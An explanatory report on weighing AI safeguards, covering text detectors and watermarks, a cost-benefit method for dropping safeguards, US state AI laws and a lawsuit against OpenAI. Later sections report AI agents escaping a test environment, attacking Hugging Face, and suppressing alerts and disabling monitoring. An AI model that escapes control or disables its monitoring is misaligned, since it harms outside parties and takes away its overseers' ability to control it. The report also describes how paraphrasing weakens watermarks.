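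On 20 July 2023, less than six months after releasing it, OpenAI withdrew its AI text detector because of its "low rate of accuracy". The Decoder's *OpenAI discontinues its AI text detector due to lack of accuracy* pointed out that the low accuracy had been known from the start. OpenAI didn't explain why it had changed its mind, though the feedback it had asked for may have been discouraging.

OpenAI had no replacement and said only that it was researching better methods. Teachers who still wanted a detector could use another company's. The withdrawal helped students who had been wrongly accused because of OpenAI's tool only if their teachers then stopped using detectors or found a better one. There seems to be no public record of what those teachers did.

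### The watermark that OpenAI held back

One of the better methods OpenAI was considering was a text watermark, a hidden pattern that the AI model puts into its own text. A detector instead looks for a writing style typical of AI. Partnership on AI (2024) reports that OpenAI hired a researcher to work on watermarking in 2022. That year Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist working at OpenAI, proposed the approach that Claude's watermark also derives from.

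Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. After "the weather today was cold and", it could write "grey" or "overcast". Normally a random number determines which word it writes. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine this instead. The text looks the same to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match the key more often than they would by chance.

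A simplified example shows why editing weakens the mark. Suppose a passage contains 100 choices between two equally good words.

1. Text without a watermark matches the key about 50 times by luck, and watermarked text matches all 100 times.
2. If each choice depends on the four words before it, the match is reliable only while all five words stay the same.
3. After someone changes a quarter of the words at random, the chance of this is 0.75^5, or about 24%.
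4. The passage now matches about 24 times because of the watermark and 38 times by luck, for a total of 62.

A detector would need a threshold of about 62 matches to wrongly flag only about 1% of unmarked passages, and it would then miss roughly half of the edited passages. A longer passage would be easier to detect because random variation averages out.

In August 2024, OpenAI explained why it hadn't released its text watermark. It had put images and audio first, according to an update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool* quotes the company's description of the watermark as highly accurate and resistant to small changes, but "trivial to circumvention by bad actors" who altered the whole text. OpenAI also worried that the watermark could stigmatise non-native speakers who use AI to help them write in English.

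OpenAI had a commercial reason to hesitate too. Willison (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on the company's internal documents. In one survey, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But in a survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

### Why both companies now watermark text

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text. It hadn't used a text watermark while OpenAI was holding back its own, so the two companies' decisions were less opposed than they appear. Until that July, according to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic stated on its transparency page that it was keeping up with research on the subject. OpenAI also adopted a watermark in October 2026.

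Both companies cited the EU's AI Act as the reason, since it requires AI providers to mark generated text so that machines can identify it. The watermark's main weaknesses remain. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations", and Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the mark.

The law reduced what a company loses by being the first to add a watermark. In 2024, a developer that was alone in adding one could lose customers to rivals, and anyone who wanted unmarked text could switch to a rival. By August 2026, around 190 organisations, including several major AI developers, had signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content. As a result, each company risks losing fewer customers by watermarking, and its watermark is a little more useful to everyone else, although people can still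 run open-weight models that don't add one.

EU officials also knew that they were asking for a weak safeguard. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the code generally requires several layers of marking, including signed metadata (a label attached to a file) and a hidden watermark, because no single technique is enough. Layering makes sense for images, but copying text into an email leaves the metadata behind, so for much text the watermark is the only layer left.

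The two companies still differ in how widely they watermark text. Anthropic does it worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. OpenAI is adding a watermark to eligible ChatGPT text only in the EU, though business customers elsewhere can turn it on, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

Rijo also reports OpenAI's test results, at a target of 1% false positives. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (about 150 words), and in about 95% of those twice as long. It did much worse on mathematics, where there is less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

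At those rates, if all 100 AI essays in the teacher's pile carried the watermark, the teacher would catch 80 of them and wrongly flag nine honest ones, far better than with the 2023 detector. If all the cheats changed a quarter of their words, the teacher would catch 17 and still wrongly flag nine, so the watermark would mostly catch students who hadn't tried to hide their use of AI.

Honest users also objected. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argued that a writing tool shouldn't give up any quality for a hidden mark. Anthropic says it found no loss of quality in internal tests. It also cites tests by Google DeepMind, which invented this version of the method and found no significant difference in users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers. That is good evidence that readers don't notice, though it can't rule out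 very small effects.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises a concern that is harder to answer, which is that people who use Claude only to tidy up or translate their own writing could end up with an AI mark on it. Anthropic replies that the watermark affects only words Claude chooses, so light proofreading may leave too little to detect. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so someone who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English will get a fully marked essay. Such writers are close to the group OpenAI was worried about in 2024.

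Both companies have tried to limit the damage by controlling who can check for the mark. In 2023, anyone could paste a student's essay into OpenAI's detector, but OpenAI offers its current detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, because of the risk of errors. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and educational organisations, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, which also warns that a mark doesn't prove Claude was the original author.

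### How the decisions compare

| Safeguard | Was there a better replacement? | Did the safeguard itself do harm? | Could the maker bring it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSS Auditor | Yes, for websites that set it up | Yes, it leaked information and broke some sites | Yes, in a browser update |
| Forced password changes | Yes, for organisations that adopt it | Yes, it took up time and encouraged predictable passwords | Yes, by changing a setting |
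| AI-text detector | No | Probably, through false accusations | Yes, it ran on OpenAI's website |
| Text watermark, held back until 2026 | No | Possibly, by stigmatising some honest users | Yes, but only for new text |

The detector shows that a developer doesn't always need a replacement before removing a safeguard. If most of the people it flags are innocent, having no detector may be better. A replacement was more important for password expiry, which did stop some thieves. An organisation that dropped it without adding anything would lose that protection.

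The makers of the XSS Auditor had the strongest case for removal, because attackers could use the filter to harm the people it was meant to protect. That made it dangerous to keep even if it sometimes worked. The watermark's known harms are milder, which is partly why a change in the law was enough to make OpenAI reverse its decision.

Removing a protection is much less risky if the developer can reverse it, but some of the effects may be permanent. OpenAI can watermark what ChatGPT writes today, but it can't mark the text ChatGPT generated in earlier years. The record companies had a similar problem when they gave up DRM, since they couldn't put locks back on songs they had already sold. By contrast, id Software could have restored Doom Eternal's anti-cheat program in another update.

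These cases probably make removal look safer than it is, because failed removals may be under-reported. A company that dropped a safeguard and then suffered many attacks would have good reason to restore it quietly. Even OpenAI, which had no attack to hide, announced the end of its detector in a short note added to an old post. The browser makers discussed their decision on public mailing lists, but most companies make such decisions in private.

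## How can a developer work out whether to keep, loosen, replace or drop a safeguard?

Software makers that removed a safeguard usually gave reasons, such as leaks or low accuracy, but rarely said what the safeguard had been worth. A developer can compare the options by estimating the value of each over a year. The yearly value of keeping a safeguard is

H × a × (1 − s) + D − R − F − X − M

where

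- H is the harm expected in a year if the developer removes this safeguard and leaves the others in place
- a is the share of that harm the safeguard stops
- s is the share of the stopped harm that moves elsewhere and does equal damage there
- D is the value of what the safeguard helps the developer detect, such as accounts to ban
- R is the cost of running it
- F is the loss to legitimate users from friction and false positives
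- X is the harm the safeguard itself does, such as the leaks from Chrome's script filter
- M is the cost of false reassurance.

The other options are measured against dropping the safeguard, so dropping it has a value of zero. The share *a* is a share of harm rather than of attacks, because a few attackers may cause most of the harm.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An online service expects $10 million of harm a year without a filter. The filter stops 15% of that harm, but 40% of what it stops moves to other services, so the filter prevents $0.9 million of harm overall. It costs $0.3 million to run and costs legitimate users $1.0 million in lost time and blocked requests. D, X and M are zero.

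| Option | Share of harm stopped | Harm prevented | Running cost | Loss to users | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the filter as it is | 15% | $0.90m | $0.3m | $1.0m | −$0.40m |
| Loosen it | 12% | $0.72m | $0.3m | $0.2m | +$0.22m |
| Replace it | 20% | $1.20m | $0.5m | $0.3m | +$0.40m |
| Drop it | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A developer who compared only keeping the filter with dropping it would drop it and miss the $0.22 million that loosening it would gain. Most of the cost to users comes from the strictest part of the filter. That part raises the share of harm stopped from 12% to 15%, which prevents another $0.18 million of harm but costs users another $0.8 million.

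The replacement is worth $0.18 million a year more than the loosened filter. If switching costs $0.5 million, the developer needs almost three years to recover the money, and attackers may have learned to beat the replacement by then.

The best choice depends on H. Leaving the replacement aside, the developer should drop the filter if H is below about $7 million, loosen it if H is between $7 million and $44 million, and keep the original setting if H is higher. If H is $1 billion, the original setting breaks even if it stops 0.22% of the harm, because $1.3 million divided by 60% of $1 billion is 0.0022. A safeguard that fails nearly every time can therefore be worth keeping if the danger is large enough.

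Setting D, X and M to zero also affects the result. If the filter's records helped the developer prevent another $0.5 million of abuse, keeping the original setting would gain $0.1 million a year.

### Where the estimate can go wrong

The hardest figure to estimate is usually a. Developers can measure it by attacking the system with and without the safeguard, but real attackers may behave differently from testers. If a could be from 5% to 25%, keeping the original filter is worth between −$1.0 million and +$0.2 million.

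Working out the break-even point first helps because a developer may be fairly sure that a, the share of harm a filter stops, is above 8% without knowing whether it is 12% or 16%. The original filter has to stop 21.7% of the harm for its benefits to match its drawbacks, and the loosened one has to stop 8.3%.

Rare catastrophes cause a worse problem, because the best choice can change with the estimated probability of the disaster. Suppose nearly all of H comes from one possible disaster that would cost $10 billion. If the chance of it happening in a given year is one in 10,000, H is $1 million and the developer should drop the filter. At one in 1,000, H is $10 million and the developer should loosen it. At one in 100, H is $100 million and the original setting is best. If the developer thinks these three rates are equally likely, the average H is $37 million, and 90% of it comes from the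 most pessimistic rate.

Past experience is little help in choosing between them, because a decade without a disaster is 90% likely even if the yearly chance of one is 1 in 100. Most of the calculation therefore depends on expert judgement about the worst case, and a developer should say so when presenting the result.

A safeguard may also benefit a company but not society if it moves harm elsewhere. Suppose 90% of the harm that the loosened filter keeps off a company's service moves to competitors. If the company bears all the harm on its own service, it would gain $0.7 million a year from the filter, while society as a whole would lose $0.38 million. A bank whose fraud checks send thieves to other banks could be in this position.

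The opposite happens when the victims are outsiders. With displacement back at 40%, society gains $0.22 million from the loosened filter. But if the company bears all the costs and only a tenth of the harm, it loses $0.38 million by keeping the filter and has a commercial reason to drop it. This can easily happen with AI misuse, so a developer should calculate the filter's net benefit to society as well as to itself.

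### Why safeguards are easier to add than to remove

Anyone who proposes dropping a safeguard will hear that it might still be needed. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Herley argues that no observation can disprove that claim.

Nobody can prove that a system is secure by observing it, because a break-in, which would prove it insecure, may still happen. This makes it impossible to disprove the claim that a measure is necessary, since someone would have to show that a system without the measure is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase characters at a large online retailer for 15 years without trouble, but that doesn't disprove the claim that somebody will eventually guess it.

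New attacks can justify adding measures, but no evidence can justify removing one, so wasteful measures accumulate. Together, they can become impossible to follow. For example, someone who follows the advice to use a different, moderately strong password for each of 100 accounts has to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi.

The claim that a measure merely improves security can be hard to disprove, though it sounds easier to test. If researchers compare people who use the measure with people who don't and find that both groups do equally well, its supporters can still defend it. It may be a backup, like lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. Attackers may also be using an easier route for now and return to the one this measure blocks when the easier route closes.

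The attack may also be too rare for the comparison to detect the safeguard's effect. Suppose one user in a million falls victim each year, and a safeguard halves that rate. A trial would need about 45 million users in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the attack affects one user in 1,000, about 45,000 in each group would be enough.

Herley's partial solution is to state in advance the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. For example, shipwrecks could disprove the claim "More passengers survive a sinking if the ship has lifeboats." A condition such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, since a supporter can always reply that the attackers weren't motivated enough. Nobody can disprove a prediction that an attack will happen some day, so it also helps to set a time limit, such as two years.

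Redefining security as something measurable doesn't tell developers how much harm a safeguard prevents. Longer passwords resist more guesses, but that doesn't establish that fewer accounts get hijacked. Likewise, the number of hours it takes to jailbreak an AI model is a useful measure of effort, but not of the harm prevented.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that claims about security should evolve through counterexamples, as Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos described for science and mathematics. This works for the claim that a safeguard is sufficient, because a single bypass disproves the claim and the developer can then improve the safeguard. It is less useful for the claim that a safeguard is necessary, because according to Herley no counterexample to that claim can appear.

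Herley's logic is sound, but a developer can drop a safeguard without proving it unnecessary. They need only show that its drawbacks outweigh the most harm it could plausibly prevent. Herley himself thinks estimating probabilities is very useful in practice, because real attackers have limited knowledge and can't change methods without effort or expense.

His argument matters most for safeguards that demand repeated effort, such as password rules. An unnecessary rule wastes people's time every day, whereas an unnecessary encryption method may waste some engineering work only once.

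### A procedure for removing a safeguard

A developer who suspects that a safeguard no longer earns its keep can take these steps.

1. **Measure the bypass in use.** Find out how much of the actual abuse got past the safeguard, what the bypass costs and how many people can get it. A demonstration by an expert doesn't answer this.
2. **Switch the safeguard off for a random sample, where that is safe.** Leave the other layers running, and write down beforehand which result would justify removal.
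3. **Compare the best replacement.** Include the cost of switching, and test the replacement against attackers who have had time to adapt to it.
4. **Set an expiry date.** The safeguard lapses on that date unless somebody renews it with fresh evidence, so its supporters have to make the case for keeping it. For a safeguard against catastrophes, the date should trigger a review and never an automatic shutdown.
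5. **Announce the change.** People who relied on the safeguard need time to make other arrangements. The developer can explain what the safeguard will no longer cover without publishing details that help attackers.
6. **Keep a way back.** Maintain the old system for a while, and decide in advance how large a rise in abuse would bring it back.

A trial can settle the question even if the safeguard clearly works. Suppose the filter in the worked example checks new accounts, and the developer switches it off for half of 100,000 sign-ups. In the unfiltered half, 1,150 accounts turn out to be abusive, compared with 1,000 in the filtered half. If every abusive account does equal harm, the filter stops about 13% of the harm, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 20%.

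Even the top of that range is below the 21.7% that the original setting needs, so the developer has good grounds to stop using the filter at that setting. The trial doesn't justify dropping the filter altogether, because the developer hasn't tested the loosened version, which needs to stop only 8.3%.

Attackers can distort a trial in either direction. If they don't know that the filter is off for some accounts, those it usually deters will stay away, and the filter will look less useful than it is. But an attacker with 500 accounts will probably notice that some of them face fewer checks and may move all the abuse to those, which would make the filter look more useful than it is. Putting accounts that share a payment card or network in the same group makes it harder to move abuse this way, and running the trial for longer gives attackers time to respond.

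### When a trial would be reckless

A developer shouldn't test a safeguard by switching it off for real users if one failure could irreversibly harm people who never agreed to the test. A classifier that blocks help with biological weapons is the clearest example.

The developer would also learn almost nothing from such a trial. Suppose removing the classifier for everyone would lead to one disaster every 1,000 years on average. If the developer removes it for 1% of users for a year, and attackers are spread evenly, the chance of a disaster in that group is one in 100,000. The developer would almost certainly see no disaster, whether or not the classifier was useful. An attacker who discovered the gap could also exploit it.

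Trials on a small sample are also impossible for open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

Safer tests can provide some of the same information. Paid testers can attack the system with and without the safeguard in an isolated environment. A developer can also run a looser classifier alongside the strict one. The strict one still decides what to block, while experts review the blocked requests that the looser one would have allowed. This gives a good estimate of how many legitimate users would benefit, but a less reliable estimate of the added danger, because attackers haven't had a chance to respond to the looser rules.

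An isolated test is safe only if the isolation works. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, limit AI developers' freedom to quietly drop a safeguard they have promised to use, though neither law forbids dropping one.

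Both laws put their main duties on large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires each of these companies to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Neither law lists the safeguards a framework must contain.

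A company that wants to drop a safeguard its framework promises therefore has to change the framework first. If the change is a "material modification", the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need approval, and the public may learn of the change only afterwards. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that SB 53 doesn't define a material modification, so companies have some room to decide which changes count.

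When the company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and the steps it took to follow its framework. It may omit details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, so it doesn't have to tell attackers exactly which safeguard it removed.

Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. A company that removed a classifier and kept advertising its protection could break this rule. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, but this exemption doesn't excuse a company for failing to follow its own framework.

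These duties apply only to catastrophic risks, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain serious acts without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer can drop a safeguard against spam or insults without changing its framework, unless it promised that safeguard there.

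Both laws exclude the risk from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad type of AI model these companies make. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion just because a competitor's model gives the same answer, although that would count in the developer's favour under the draft scale for grading jailbreaks.

In California, breaking these rules can cost up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and rules out private lawsuits under the act. New York's limits were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a company that only just qualifies as large,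 $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity may deter companies more than the penalty does.

The laws could also encourage companies to promise less. A commitment to "screen every biology request with two classifiers" is easy to enforce, but a company that commits only to "apply appropriate safeguards" can drop either classifier without changing its framework. New York's law may limit this, because it requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject and lets a state office add reporting and publication rules.

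A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, shows how much a safety framework's wording matters. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and it said it had activated the associated safeguards. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected this reading but called its own wording "ambiguous".

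### California's case against OpenAI

Following SB 53 doesn't protect a developer from other laws, because the act's duties add to existing ones. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

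Bonta alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while training and experimenting with models. He says OpenAI knew these models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and, weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

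According to the complaint, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of it days later from Hugging Face, and admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, the complaint says. Bonta also cited OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

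OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. It said it had strengthened its safeguards since July and published its own technical report and an independent one. Bonta's claims remain allegations that he would have to prove in court.

He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. He is also seeking restitution and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

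The complaint argues that the public shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. If the court agrees, developers will have a stronger financial reason to count harm to outsiders when they judge what a safeguard is worth, even for unreleased models.
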